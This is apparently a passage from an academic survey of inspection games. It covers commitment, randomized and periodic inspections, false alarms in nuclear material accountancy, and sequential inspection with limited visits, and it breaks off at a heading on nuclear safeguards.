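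*Relational Enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) illustrates the temptation to save money on inspections with the Boeing 737 MAX. From the early 2000s, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) saved money by increasingly letting manufacturers certify their own aircraft. By 2018 Boeing was certifying nearly all of its own work. Two crashes then killed 346 people, and a congressional investigation largely blamed "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The case shows how the wish to save money can wear down oversight when the regulator trusts the company, although the FAA delegated its checks openly rather than secretly breaking a commitment.

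A legal mandate is the most direct remedy. A statute can require the inspector to visit a fifth of all sites, chosen at random, but somebody then has to check the inspector. Suppose a supervisor examines one in ten of the inspector's decisions, and skipping a required visit saves the inspector 1 unit. The inspector will then make the visit only if the penalty for skipping it is at least 10 units. The supervisor is also tempted to stop checking, though checking takes less work if it only means comparing a list of draws with a list of visits. It is also easier to enforce the number of visits than their quality, since an inspector could meet a quota with short visits to convenient sites.

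If the legislature fixes the budget by paying for 200 visits in advance, and the inspector can't spend the money on anything else, skipping a visit saves nothing. The inspection cost c, which taxpayers have already paid, is then zero when the inspector decides whether to go. But after a year in which inspectors found no violations, the legislature may conclude that it can halve their funding in the next budget. This would reduce the inspection probability from 0.2 to 0.1, and with F = 4, every inspectee in the example would begin to violate.

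### Delegating inspection to someone with different incentives

The government can also delegate audit decisions to someone who wants to inspect. Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, study a government that audits income tax returns. The public can observe the totals of its audit policy but not how it divides the audit budget among taxpayers, so the government can commit only to the totals. This achieves less than full commitment would if the government runs the audits itself, but it can achieve the full-commitment result by appointing a manager whose pay depends on the same totals.

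Delegating audits to a manager helps the government, even though it adds no information, because the manager has different motives. The government cares about taxpayers' welfare and would like to revise the audits once the returns are in. A manager who cares about pay will carry out whatever policy the pay scheme rewards most, and the government can design that scheme beforehand.

The government must choose carefully what to reward. In the running example, a bonus for each violation caught would fail under full compliance, because a manager who bears the cost of 1 per visit would have nothing to catch and so would not visit. Paying slightly more than 1 for each visit the draw selects would get the visits done, but it would also reward superficial ones. The arrangement works only if the government cannot secretly change the manager's contract or instructions after the taxpayers have filed.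 A delegated inspector may also take bribes.

Di Porto, Persico and Sahuguet used Italian audit data to estimate the loss from leaving enforcement decentralized, compared with a policy to which the authority could commit. They simulated the committed policy, which nobody had observed in operation, so the estimate depends on their model of taxpayers.

### Why repeated play favours visible schedules

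An inspector that deals with the same inspectees repeatedly may keep inspecting to protect its reputation, but random inspection makes that reputation hard to judge. If the inspector skips a randomly selected visit, the inspectee sees only a day without a visit, as on most days.

One inspectee can learn little from its own record about whether the inspector is keeping its word. With an inspection probability of 0.2 per period, it expects four visits over 20 periods, but even if the inspector keeps its word, the chance of two or fewer is about 21%. Two visits are therefore poor evidence that the inspector has halved its rate. If 50 inspectees pool their records, however, they expect 200 visits in 1,000 periods, and a total near 100 would be almost impossible if the inspector were keeping its word.

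Wagner and Knoepfle conclude that an inspector that cannot commit to a policy in advance should use a predictable schedule. If the inspector misses an expected visit, the inspectee notices and stops trying to comply, which gives the inspector a reason to turn up. In the best arrangement in their model, inspections are regular as long as the inspectee reports that it is complying. If it reports a failure, it pays a fine, and inspections stop until it reports compliance again. The inspectee makes its maximum effort throughout, even without a commitment from the inspector.

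This differs from the earlier example, in which a visit every fifth day led to violations on the other four, because violations here last longer. Wagner and Knoepfle treat compliance as a condition that persists until a random event changes it, and neglect makes a change for the worse more likely. A badly maintained plant will probably still be badly maintained when the inspector arrives. Fare dodging leaves no evidence by the next day, so a known schedule cannot deter it on the days between inspections.

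Wagner and Knoepfle find that, even for lasting violations, an inspector who could commit to random visits would spend less on inspection than one who visits predictably. They therefore suggest having different people plan and carry out inspections, or drawing a sample of sites and publishing inspection records that anyone can verify.

### Draws that others can check

von Stengel describes a leader that uses a "roulette wheel" or another device whose probabilities others can verify. The device operates at the same time as the inspectee makes its choice, so the inspectee cannot wait for the result. He also suggests that a treaty could fix an overall inspection frequency and provide for a public randomization device.

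The inspector and the inspectee can run a simple version without a machine. Each morning, both seal a number from 1 to 5 in an envelope. In the evening they open the envelopes together, and an inspection follows if the numbers match. If the inspector picks at random, the chance of a match is one in five whatever the inspectee does. The inspectee can also pick at random, which keeps the inspector from lowering that chance. Both would know if the inspector skipped an inspection after a match. The method works only if evidence of a violation lasts until the evening, and it doesn't show how carefully the inspector looks.

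An inspector can announce more than how often it will inspect. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992), the inspector announces a complete test procedure, which fixes in advance the measurements that will trigger an alarm. The inspectee then decides whether to behave legally, knowing the procedure but not the measurements to come. Avenhaus and Okada write that various international safeguards systems use this principle. An inspector that publishes its inspection rate but keeps the right to reinterpret the results has committed to only part of its policy.

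### What the inspectee must be able to see

An inspectee decides whether to comply based on the inspection rate it expects. If the inspector checks one time in four but the inspectee thinks it is one in ten, the inspectee violates every time and the inspector loses 8.25 per round, even though the same policy would secure full compliance if the inspectee knew the true rate. Keeping the overall rate secret therefore wastes inspections when inspectees underestimate it. When they overestimate it, secrecy helps until enough of them share their experiences.

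The inspectee needs to know the inspection probability and the penalty, and needs some evidence that the inspector carries out the draws. The inspectee must not learn the result of a draw in time to act on it. Publishing inspections after they are completed provides this evidence without disclosing a draw too early, as long as past visits do not reveal where the next one will be.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti give an example in which a known audit rate changes what an applicant does. A rejected loan applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or exaggerate their assets at a cost of 0.2, plus a further 2 if caught. If the lender audits claims about assets 5% of the time, the expected cost of lying is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant lies. If the lender audits 40% of the time, the expected cost rises to 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume that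 applicants see the rate before they act, which suits published audit criteria and checks required by statute. They offer the model only as a benchmark when audits are concealed.

### Spreading inspections or concentrating them

Suppose an inspector responsible for 1,000 sites can make only 100 visits per round. If it spreads them evenly, each site faces an inspection probability of 0.1, which is below the threshold of 0.2, so every site violates and the inspector loses 9,300. It could instead choose 500 sites, announce which they are, and visit 100 of them at random. Those 500 sites now face a probability of 0.2 and comply. The other 500 know that no inspector will come, so they violate, but the same number of visits has halved the violations and reduced the inspector's loss to 5,100.

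The inspector must announce which 500 sites it has chosen, because a site that did not know whether it was among them would still put its probability of inspection at 0.1 and violate. But the inspector must keep secret which of the 500 it will visit, since a site that expected no visit would violate.

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, used the same reasoning to ask whether schools should tell pupils what an exam will cover, by analogy with police on the roads. When police are few, they should reveal where they are, because drivers will then at least slow down on those roads. When police are plentiful, or the fine is high compared with the benefit of speeding, they should keep their positions secret so that drivers slow down everywhere. The fine matters in the same way for the inspector with 100 visits. If F rises from 4 to 9, the threshold falls to 0.1, and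 spreading the visits evenly secures compliance at all 1,000 sites for a loss of 100.

Concentration can also make matters worse when inspectees differ. Suppose half of 1,000 sites comply if their probability of inspection is at least 0.05, and the other half only if it is at least 0.4. Spreading 100 visits evenly leaves 500 sites violating. Concentrating the visits on 250 sites, each inspected with probability 0.4, leaves 750 violating, because many sites that a small risk would have deterred now face none. The better policy depends on how violations respond to each additional inspection. Concentrating works better when a low probability of inspection deters almost no one but a somewhat higher one deters many.

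The inspector can choose sites by lottery each time. In *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) show that short, randomly chosen periods of intense policing can be the best policy for police with a variety of aims. They find support for the theory in Belgian police traffic data and use their model to estimate how much speeding additional enforcement would deter. The data are better evidence of how drivers respond than of why the police acted, because staffing or a recent accident could also cause bursts of enforcement.

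A crackdown relies on commitment too, because drivers slow down where the police have announced checks, which gives the police a reason not to turn up. A crackdown also leaves known gaps, so a speeding driver can use another road, and a company may be able to move a forbidden activity to a site that isn't covered. For a treaty on nuclear material, where a single violation could be disastrous, announcing that half the plants will not be visited would be hard to justify even if it reduced the expected number of violations.

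## False alarms and missed violations

The models so far assume that an inspection always detects a violation if there is one and never produces a false alarm. But many inspections rely on measurements, which have errors. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg. It should then hold 110 kg, but the inspector measures only 107 kg. Either somebody took 3 kg or the instruments were slightly wrong.

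Nuclear accountants call this difference material unaccounted for, or MUF. It equals the opening stock plus the net flow into the plant, minus the closing stock. Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, treat it as normally distributed. Its mean is the amount diverted, which is zero at an honest plant, and its variance is the sum of the variances of the stock and flow measurements. If the standard deviation σ is 1.5 kg, an honest plant will show a shortfall of 3 kg or more about one year in 44.

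The inspector has to choose a threshold s and raise an alarm if the MUF exceeds it. The false alarm probability α is the chance that an honest plant exceeds the threshold. The missed-detection probability β is the chance that a plant stays below it after diverting an amount μ:

α = 1 − Φ(s/σ) and β = Φ((s − μ)/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With the same instruments, the inspector can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other.

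Any hypothesis test involves the same trade-off, but usually nobody arranges the data to mislead the statistician. An inspectee, however, can alter the records and choose whether to take material all at once or gradually. The 2002 survey by Avenhaus and colleagues therefore presents inspection as a hypothesis test extended into a game.

### Choosing a test against an opponent

In this game, the inspectee decides whether to violate and, if so, how to spread the violation over periods or records. The inspector chooses a test, which is a rule that determines which observations trigger an alarm. Avenhaus and Zamir solve the game by splitting it into two parts.

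The first part of the analysis assumes that the inspectee will violate and that α is already fixed. The players then disagree only about β, which the inspectee wants as high as possible and the inspector as low as possible, so this part is a zero-sum game. The second part uses the gains and penalties to determine α and the violation probability q.

If the inspector knew the inspectee's plan, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, would give the best test. The inspector would raise an alarm when the data were sufficiently more likely under the plan than under compliance, and no other test with the same α would have a lower β. Since the inspector does not know the plan, it looks for the test with the lowest β against the worst plan the inspectee could choose. The lemma still shows how well any test can do against a given plan.

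### How a test that misses most violations can deter

Under inspector leadership, the inspector announces the test and the inspectee then decides. Let e be the cost of a false accusation to the inspectee. A violation earns βg − (1 − β)F on average, while compliance costs αe. The inspectee does at least as well by complying if

βg − (1 − β)F ≤ −αe, or equivalently β ≤ (F − αe)/(g + F).

Avenhaus and Okada show that the inspector should choose the α at which the two sides are equal, because a lower α would encourage violations and a higher one would only add false alarms.

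The table compares three thresholds for g = 1, F = 4 and e = 1, assuming a violation means diverting 3 kg, or two standard deviations.

| Alarm if MUF exceeds | α | β | Payoff from violating | Payoff from complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.47 kg | 5% | 36% | −2.19 | −0.05 |
| 4.26 kg | 0.2% | 80% | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| 5.25 kg | 0.02% | 93% | 0.67 | −0.0002 |

The middle test is just enough to deter. Its alarm threshold is 1.26 kg above the amount a violator would take, so it catches a violator only if measurement errors add at least that much to the shortfall. That happens one time in five, which is enough because a caught violator loses four times what an undetected one gains. The detection rate was the same in the basic game, where the inspector visited one time in five and saw everything.

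Better instruments would reduce false alarms and leave β almost unchanged. If σ were 3 kg instead of 1.5, the least strict test that still deters violations would have an α of about 3.5% and a β of 79%. With no measurements, the inspector would have to accuse a quarter of all plants at random to deter violations.

The example assumes that the inspector knows g. If a violation were worth 4 to the inspectee instead of 1, the inspector would have to lower the threshold to about 3 kg, which gives an α of 2.3% and a β of 50%. An inspector that kept the threshold at 4.26 kg would not deter this inspectee and would miss four out of five of its violations.

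The inspector may also be unable to measure every plant every year. If it inspects with probability p, the deterrence threshold becomes

p = g/[(1 − β)(g + F) − αe],

which reduces to g/(g + F) when there are no errors. With the alarm at 2.47 kg, the inspector has to check about 32% of the time, and about 16 in every thousand honest plants will face a false accusation each year. With the alarm at 4.26 kg it has to check every time, but only about two in a thousand will. The better choice depends on what inspections cost compared with false accusations.

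### Without commitment

If the inspector cannot commit to a policy, false alarms discourage it from inspecting even when inspections are free. Avenhaus shows this in a game where the inspector either applies a fixed test or does nothing. An inspector that was sure the inspectee was complying would not test, because a test could only produce false alarms. The cost of false alarms has the same effect as the inspection cost c in the basic game, and the inspectee sometimes violates.

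In Avenhaus and Zamir's version, the inspector always has the data and chooses only the threshold. The equilibrium has the same α and β as under leadership, but the inspectee still sometimes violates. If a false alarm lowers the inspector's payoff by 1, with L = 10 and a = 2 as before, the inspectee violates about 0.3% of the time.

The penalty paradox does not hold here because it requires an inspector with only two actions, and this one can choose any threshold. If the penalty F rises from 4 to 9, the inspector raises its threshold from 4.26 to 4.92 kg, and the violation probability falls to about 0.13%. A reading at the old threshold was about 40 times as likely from a violator as from an honest plant, while a reading at the new one is about 96 times as likely. Fewer violations are therefore enough to make an alarm worthwhile.

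### One balance or several

An inspector could also measure the stock halfway through the year and draw up two balances instead of one, but the best test doesn't use the extra measurement. By a theorem that Avenhaus proved in 1986, and that Avenhaus and Zamir use, the best test is to add up the MUFs of all the periods and raise an alarm if the sum is too large. The intermediate stock cancels out of the sum, because an error in measuring it that makes the first MUF 1 kg too large makes the second 1 kg too small.

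The proof has two steps. First, the sum depends only on the total diverted, so the test has the same β however the inspectee divides the diversion. Second, for one division, the Neyman–Pearson test is the test on the sum, so no other test with the same α can have a lower β against that division. In this division, the inspectee takes material from each period in proportion to the covariance of that period's MUF with the sum. With two similar periods, the inspectee takes half in each.

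Testing each half-year separately can make detection much less likely. Suppose each stock measurement has a standard deviation of 1 kg and each half-year's flow about 0.35 kg, so that the balance for the whole year has the standard deviation of 1.5 kg used above. With α at 5%, a single annual balance has a 64% chance of detecting a 3 kg diversion. If the inspector instead tests each half-year separately, with the same overall α, and the inspectee takes 1.5 kg in each half, the chance of detection falls to about 35%.

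The theorem assumes that the inspectee chooses its plan at the start, that it needs a fixed total amount, and that the inspector does not care when it discovers the loss. The last assumption is the hardest to accept for plutonium. When Avenhaus and Zamir drop it, the inspector also sets an alarm threshold for the first period.

### Comparing reports with new measurements

An inspectee that takes 3 kg can also overstate its closing stock by 3 kg, so that the MUF does not reveal the loss. To guard against this, the inspector uses data verification, remeasuring some of the items and comparing the results with the reported values.

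If the inspector remeasures every item, and the errors are again normal, the theorem on material balances applies to the differences between reported and remeasured values, so the best test uses their sum. Suppose the closing stock is in 20 containers, and the difference for each has a standard deviation of about a third of a kilogram. An inspectee that overstates every container by 0.15 kg overstates the total by 3 kg without making any single container look suspicious. The sum of the differences has a standard deviation of 1.5 kg, so the test detects the fraud as often as the annual balance detected the diversion.

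The problem is harder if the inspector can remeasure only five containers. If the inspectee puts the whole 3 kg on one container, there is a 75% chance that the inspector will not pick it, but the difference will be glaring if it does. If the inspectee spreads the falsification evenly, the inspector always sees a small part of it. With α at 10%, a test on the sum of the differences detects the concentrated falsification about 32% of the time and the even one about 39%, so the inspectee does better to concentrate. With α at 0.2%, the figures are 22% and 3%, so it does better to spread the falsification. The inspector's best test also depends on which plan the inspectee chooses. Adding up the differences works best against an even falsification, while looking for a single large difference works better against a concentrated one.

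*On saddlepoints of two-person zero-sum games with applications to data verification tests* (2000) proves that a zero-sum game has a solution, called a saddlepoint, under three conditions. One player's set of options must be compact (roughly, closed and bounded), the other player must have a best reply to every randomized strategy, and the payoff must vary continuously in a certain sense. The paper applies this result to a game in which an inspectee reports a set of observations to an inspector, who then verifies them. At a saddlepoint, the inspector can guarantee a certain detection probability whatever the inspectee falsifies, and the inspectee can prevent the inspector from achieving a higher one. Proving that a saddlepoint exists does not by itself identify which test the inspector should use.

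### Penalties that fall on the innocent

A higher penalty lets an inspector that leads inspect less, but false alarms are a reason to keep the penalty down. If nobody can tell after an alarm whether the accused is guilty, an innocent inspectee pays the same penalty as a guilty one, so e = F. The deterrence condition becomes

(1 − β − α)F ≥ βg.

The penalty's deterrent effect now depends on how much more likely a violator is to trigger an alarm (probability 1 − β) than an honest inspectee (probability α), so no penalty would deter anyone if the two probabilities were equal.

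A harsh penalty can also keep honest parties out of a voluntary regime. With a false alarm rate α of 5%, a compliant state expects to lose 0.2 per period if the penalty F is 4 and 0.45 if F is 9. If membership is worth 0.3 per period, the state joins under the lower penalty but stays out under the higher one, leaving the inspector with no access to its plants.

The inspector can offset this by raising the alarm threshold as the penalty rises. Avenhaus and Zamir computed equilibria for two periods in which a false accusation carries the same penalty for the inspectee as a true one. When the penalty rises from 0.4 to 6 times the gain from an undetected diversion, the false-alarm probability α falls from 50% to 1.7% and the probability β of missing a diversion rises from 14% to 84%. The inspectee's expected loss falls by about half, because false accusations become rarer faster than the penalty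 grows. The probability of a diversion falls from 87% to 41%, but the probability of an undetected one rises from 12% to a peak of 38% before falling slightly. The diversion rates are so high partly because the calculation assumes that the inspector's loss from an alarm is 80% of the loss from a missed diversion, so the direction of the changes is more informative than their size.

False alarms therefore limit penalties most where the inspector cannot or will not change α. They matter less if a second, more careful investigation can clear the innocent before any penalty. Then e includes only the harm from disruption and suspicion, so F can rise without raising e much. *Inspector Leadership* points out that both sides want to avoid false alarms, so both have an interest in such a procedure.

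### Setting α by convention

The inspector rarely knows g, F and e, which it needs to find the α that just deters violations. The usual solution is to fix α by convention, as Avenhaus and Krieger do in their model of a single inspection with both kinds of error. They follow what they call standard statistical practice and treat the choice of α as a separate problem.

Dresher, Messinger and Moglewer (1980), in *A Simplified Game Theory Model for the Optimum Alarm Level*, argue that conventional alarm levels hide value judgments, perhaps even from the people who make the decisions. They describe the nuclear industry as setting its alarm levels arbitrarily, for example at the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. In their model, the best threshold makes the expected cost of a false alarm equal to the expected cost of a missed diversion. An inspector that sets the alarm at 2σ to catch a diversion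 of 4σ has a 2.3% chance of a false alarm (α) and a 2.3% chance of missing the diversion (β), so it has implicitly decided that the two errors are equally costly.

By that rule, the test in the example that barely deters, with an α of 0.2% and a β of 80%, would make sense only if a false alarm were about 350 times as harmful as a missed diversion. The rule gives this odd result because the diverter in the model faces no penalty of its own, so the test counts as useful only for the diversions it catches, not for those it deters.

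A conventional α of 5% is easier to defend as an allowance for not knowing how much a violator would gain. With F = 4 and e = 1, it deters anyone who would gain less than about 6.9 from diverting 3 kg, whereas an α of 0.2% deters only those who would gain 1 or less. However, it also produces about 50 false alarms a year among a thousand honest plants, instead of two. The convention must also specify whether the 5% applies to the whole inspection or to each measurement. An inspector that tests 20 containers separately at 5% each will raise at least one false alarm at 64% of honest plants.

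## Spreading a few inspections over many periods

In the models so far, the inspector could inspect as often as it liked. But many agreements allow a fixed number of visits a year, and the inspectee can count them. After the last visit, the inspectee can break the rule for the rest of the year without risk. The inspector therefore has to decide how long to hold back its visits.

*A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) gave the first solution. An inspector may examine m of the n items in a series, deciding whether to examine each one as it comes. The items might be products leaving an assembly line under an agreement that limits military production, or seismic events under a nuclear test ban, any of which could be a secret explosion. The inspector finds a violation only by examining the item where it occurs. As in the basic game, an inspection always detects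 a violation and never produces a false alarm. In one version the inspectee plans a single violation, and in another it violates as often as it can.

### Solving the game one period at a time

After the first period, a smaller game of the same kind remains, with n − 1 periods and either m or m − 1 visits, depending on whether the inspector used one. If the values of the smaller games are known, they can go into a two-by-two table, and the first period can be solved like the basic game. The calculation starts from games with an obvious outcome. The inspectee complies if the inspector has a visit for every remaining period, and violates for as long as it wants if the inspector has no visits left.

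Von Stengel extended the method to an inspectee that plans up to k violations, each with its own reward. For example, the last of several thefts of nuclear material could be worth the most because it completes a bomb. Being caught ends the game, but the inspectee keeps the rewards from earlier successful violations. The penalty is b times the reward the violation would have brought, so b corresponds to F/g in the basic game. The first version of the model is zero-sum.

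The table gives the inspector's payoffs in the first period of a game with three periods, one visit and two intended violations, where each reward is 1 and b = 1.

| | Inspectee complies | Inspectee violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector inspects** | −2 | 1 |
| **Inspector does not inspect** | −1/3 | −4/3 |

If the inspector uses its visit when the inspectee complies, the inspectee can then violate twice without being inspected, and the inspector's payoff is −2. If the visit catches a violation, the inspector gets 1 and the game ends. If the inspector saves its visit and the inspectee complies, two periods and one visit remain, and that smaller game is worth −1/3 to the inspector. If the inspector saves its visit and the inspectee violates, the inspector loses a further 1, for a total of −4/3.

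The value of −1/3 is the inspector's expected payoff with two periods and one visit left. If the inspector visits now, its payoff is 1 if the inspectee is violating and −1 if the inspectee is complying, because the inspectee can then violate undetected in the final period. If the inspector waits, its payoff is −1 if the inspectee violates now and 0 if the inspectee complies, because the remaining visit protects the final period. If the inspector visits now with probability p, its expected payoff is −p when the inspectee complies and p − (1 − p) when the inspectee violates. The inspectee is indifferent when these are equal, so p = 1/3 and the value is −1/3.

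Returning to the first period, the inspectee is indifferent when

−2p − (1 − p)/3 = p − 4(1 − p)/3,

which gives p = 1/4. The same calculation for the inspector gives q = 5/12. The value of the whole game is −3/4, so the inspectee expects to gain three-quarters of a violation.

The visit falls in each of the first two periods with probability 1/4 and in the third with probability 1/2. Von Stengel shows that an inspector with a single visit always gives equal probability to every period except the last, which gets 1 + b times as much. A visit in the last period catches nobody, because the inspectee knows it is coming, but it leaves no free period afterwards.

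For any number of periods and visits, the inspection probability in the first period is

p = s(n − 1, m − 1)/s(n, m), where s(n, m) = C(n, 0)bᵐ + C(n, 1)bᵐ⁻¹ + … + C(n, m).

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i periods out of n. In the example, s(2, 0) = 1 and s(3, 1) = 1 + 3 = 4. If r₁ is the reward for the first successful violation, r₂ for the second and so on, the value of the game to the inspector is

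−[r₁C(n − 1, m) + r₂C(n − 2, m) + … + rₖC(n − k, m)]/s(n, m),

which in the example is −(2 + 1)/4.

When b = 0, a caught violator loses only the chance to go on violating. Every term of s(n, m) except the last is then zero, so p = C(n − 1, m − 1)/C(n, m) = m/n. With three visits in twelve months, the inspector visits in the first month with probability 3/12. In the second month, the probability is 2/11 if it visited in the first month and 3/11 if it did not. Every set of three months is therefore equally likely. A single violation succeeds three times in four, and an inspectee that violates every month until caught gets away with 2.25 violations on average.

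### Violations the inspector never learns about

The formula for p contains the number of periods, the number of visits and the penalty factor b, but not k or the rewards, so the inspector's policy is the same however many violations have already succeeded.

Solving the game backwards assumes that both players know which cell of the table they have just reached, but a real inspector that stayed at home does not know whether a violation took place. In Dresher's single-violation game, the inspector does not need to know. Once the violation has succeeded, nothing the inspector does makes any difference, so it can act as if the violation were still to come. Von Stengel's result extends this conclusion to games with several violations.

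For example, suppose two periods and one visit remain, and the visit comes now with probability p. Let r be the reward for the next violation. If the inspectee complies now, it can collect r only if the visit comes now and leaves the final period free, so it expects pr. If it violates now, it gains r if there is no visit and loses br if there is one, so it expects (1 − p)r − pbr. The two expected values are equal when p = 1/(2 + b), which does not depend on r.

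The reward cancels only because the penalty is proportional to it, and von Stengel proves that no other kind of penalty has this effect. With a fixed penalty of 4, the same calculation gives p = r/(2r + 4). That is 1/6 if the next theft is worth 1, but 5/12 if it is worth 10 because it would complete a bomb. The inspector would then need to know whether the earlier thefts had succeeded. Von Stengel defends the assumption of proportional penalties by arguing that the inspectee knows what is at stake even if the inspector does not. The assumption is still demanding, because a state caught taking the last few kilograms for a bomb would hardly face ten times the sanctions it would have faced for the first few.

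Hidden violations also make the inspectee harder to predict. In the three-period example, if the first period passes without a visit, the inspector's equilibrium policy requires only that the overall chance of a violation in the second period be 1/3. The inspectee can meet this requirement by violating with probability 1/3 whatever it did in the first period, or by violating with probability 4/7 if it complied in the first period and never if it violated.

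### When the visits run out

Von Stengel also solves the game under inspector leadership, where the inspector commits to the same probabilities in advance. Here he drops the zero-sum assumption and treats a caught violation as a loss for both sides. The inspectee then complies as long as any inspections remain. After the last one, it violates in every period until it reaches its planned number of violations.

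In the three-period example, the inspector has a 1/4 chance of using its visit in the first period, which allows two undetected violations, and a 1/4 chance of using it in the second, which allows one, so the expected number of violations is 0.75. If a caught violation causes the inspector a fifth of the loss from a missed one, as in the running example, its expected loss without commitment would equal that from 1.07 missed violations. The inspectee gains 0.75 on average with or without commitment.

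Suppose the inspector in the running example has three visits in twelve months. Since g = 1 and F = 4, b is 4. The formula gives an inspection probability of about 0.155 in the first month, which is below the usual deterrence threshold of 0.2. This still deters violations because a caught inspectee also loses the free months it might have had at the end of the year. An inspectee that violates in every free month commits 0.67 violations a year on average, compared with 2.25 if b were 0. A harsher penalty lets the inspector save its visits for longer.

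The inspector can shorten the free period by keeping more visits in reserve. Under the table's assumptions, the inspector loses 1 for each visit, deducted in advance whether or not the visit is used, and 10 for each violation.

| Visits available | Expected violations | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 9.7 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 5.6 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 6.1 |

Two extra visits cost 2 and prevent about 6 in losses, while a sixth visit costs more than it saves.

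Alternatively, the inspector can fix the probability of a visit each month instead of the number of visits each year. If each month has an independent 0.2 probability of a visit, the inspectee never reaches a month in which it is safe from inspection, and it never gains by violating. This takes an average of 2.4 visits a year, fewer than the three that left room for violations. But about one year in five will require more than three visits, and about one in fifty more than five, so the inspector still needs spare staff. An inspectorate with 100 such sites would need proportionally less spare staff, because it would make 240 visits in an average year and rarely more than 270.

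### When delay does the damage

In Dresher's game, a violation succeeds permanently if it isn't detected in the period when it occurs. Avenhaus and Krieger call this a "critical time" model, because detection after a certain deadline is worthless. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) applies such a deadline to deterrence, which requires illegal behaviour to have a smaller expected gain than legal behaviour. A leak or a hidden stockpile, by contrast, may do more harm each day until somebody finds it. Avenhaus and Krieger describe a violator in that situation as "playing for time".

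*Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections* (Diamond, 1982) solves this problem for inspections that the inspectee cannot see, such as checks by remote instruments. Suppose a thorough inspection at the end of the year reveals any violation, the inspector can make one check before then, and the harm is proportional to the time a violation goes undetected. If the check always came at mid-year, a violator could start on the first day or just after the check and go undetected for six months either way. With the best random timing, the expected time to detection is 1/e of the year, or about 4.4 months.

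A violator who waits one more day to start loses a day of violation, and gains only if the check falls on that day, because the violation can then continue until the end of the year. For the violator to be indifferent between starting and waiting, the chance of a check on any day has to be one divided by the number of days left. These chances add up to one after about 7.6 months, so the check always comes by then. The violator also always starts by then, and starts on the first day with a probability of about 37%.

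With two checks, the first falls within the first five months and the second between five and about nine and a half months. A single random number determines both dates. The expected delay drops to about 2.6 months, whereas evenly spaced checks on known dates would allow a delay of four months.

Random timing loses its advantage if the inspectee can see the visits and react to them. Suppose a violator tosses a coin at the start of the year. On heads it begins violating immediately, and on tails it begins right after the visit. If the visit comes after T months, the delay before detection is either T or 12 − T months, which averages six months whatever T is. Randomizing therefore cannot bring the average delay below six months, and a fixed mid-year visit already guarantees a delay of at most six months.

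*Playing for time* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2005) analyses a more general game in which both sides can adjust their plans during the year and inspections can raise false alarms or miss violations. Avenhaus and Krieger report, with some surprise, that the best inspection dates in this model are also fixed. As with Wagner and Knoepfle's predictable schedules, this result depends on the violation lasting until somebody finds it.

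### Random inspection or periodic review

In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) study a regulator that wants information as well as compliance. A firm's quality switches between high and low at random, and effort makes high quality more likely. Each inspection reveals the current quality to the public. The firm faces no fines but cares about its reputation. The regulator commits to an inspection policy, and the best policy depends on why it inspects.

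If the regulator mainly wants the firm to make an effort, inspections should be random with a constant hazard rate, which means that the chance of a visit tomorrow is the same however long ago the last one was. A known date gives the firm more incentive than it needs just before the visit and too little just after it. For example, suppose the effect of today's effort on the next inspection loses half its value to the firm for every six months until that inspection, and the firm makes an effort only if it expects the effect to keep at least half its value on average. Periodic visits then have to come at least every six months, or the firm will slacken after each one. Random visits can come every 8.7 months on average, because the firm always faces some chance of an early one.

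If the regulator mainly wants information, it should inspect on fixed dates. A random visit may come soon after the last one, when the regulator has little left to learn about the firm's quality.

When both aims matter, the best policy combines the two methods. After each inspection, firms get a "holiday" of fixed length with no inspections. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects some of them and moves the rest into a pool, where they face random inspections at a constant hazard rate. The holiday is shorter when information matters less, and disappears if the regulator cares only about effort.

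Varas and colleagues point to restaurants, where hygiene inspections are usually random because a kitchen can be cleaned up for a single day. By contrast, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires some aircraft checks every 400 to 600 flight hours, and finding a fault in one may prevent a disaster. These examples fit the theory but do not test it, since regulators may have chosen their schedules for other reasons, such as convenience. Whether the inspector can commit also matters. Wagner and Knoepfle favoured predictable inspections because their inspector could not.

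Whether inspections should be periodic or random can also depend on whether effort brings success or prevents failure. *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball and Knoepfle, 2023) considers an employee on a long project that ends in a breakthrough or a breakdown. The employer fires the employee if an inspection reveals shirking. Periodic inspections are best if work mainly speeds up breakthroughs, and random ones are best if it mainly delays breakdowns, because working or shirking changes the employee's attitude to risk about when punishment will come. Most compliance problems look more like preventing breakdowns, which favours random inspection.

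In both of these models, every inspection reveals the truth. Wong (2022), in *Dynamic Monitoring Design*, lets the employer design the monitoring technology and finds that the best one still produces rare signals at random times. If the employer wants to sustain effort throughout, each signal is bad news and leads to immediate dismissal. The signals become more precise and less frequent the longer the employee stays.

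Close monitoring may also drive people away. *Dynamic Test Design* (2026) cites research by Cai and colleagues on newly hired manufacturing workers, in which more monitoring improved performance but could also increase turnover. If inspectees can leave a voluntary scheme, the inspector would have to weigh such departures against the benefits of inspection.

Random timing can help even with a single review. *Midterm Review* (Cetemen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) models an organization that cannot pay large bonuses, so it rewards good work partly with better terms for the work that remains. A late review gives more accurate information about past effort but leaves less future work to use as a reward. A very early review does more harm than good because it reveals almost nothing. Choosing the date at random can ease this conflict between information and incentives. The review measures everything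 the employee has produced up to that date, so the purpose of the randomness is not to surprise a violator.

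## Random inspection in nuclear safeguards and arms control

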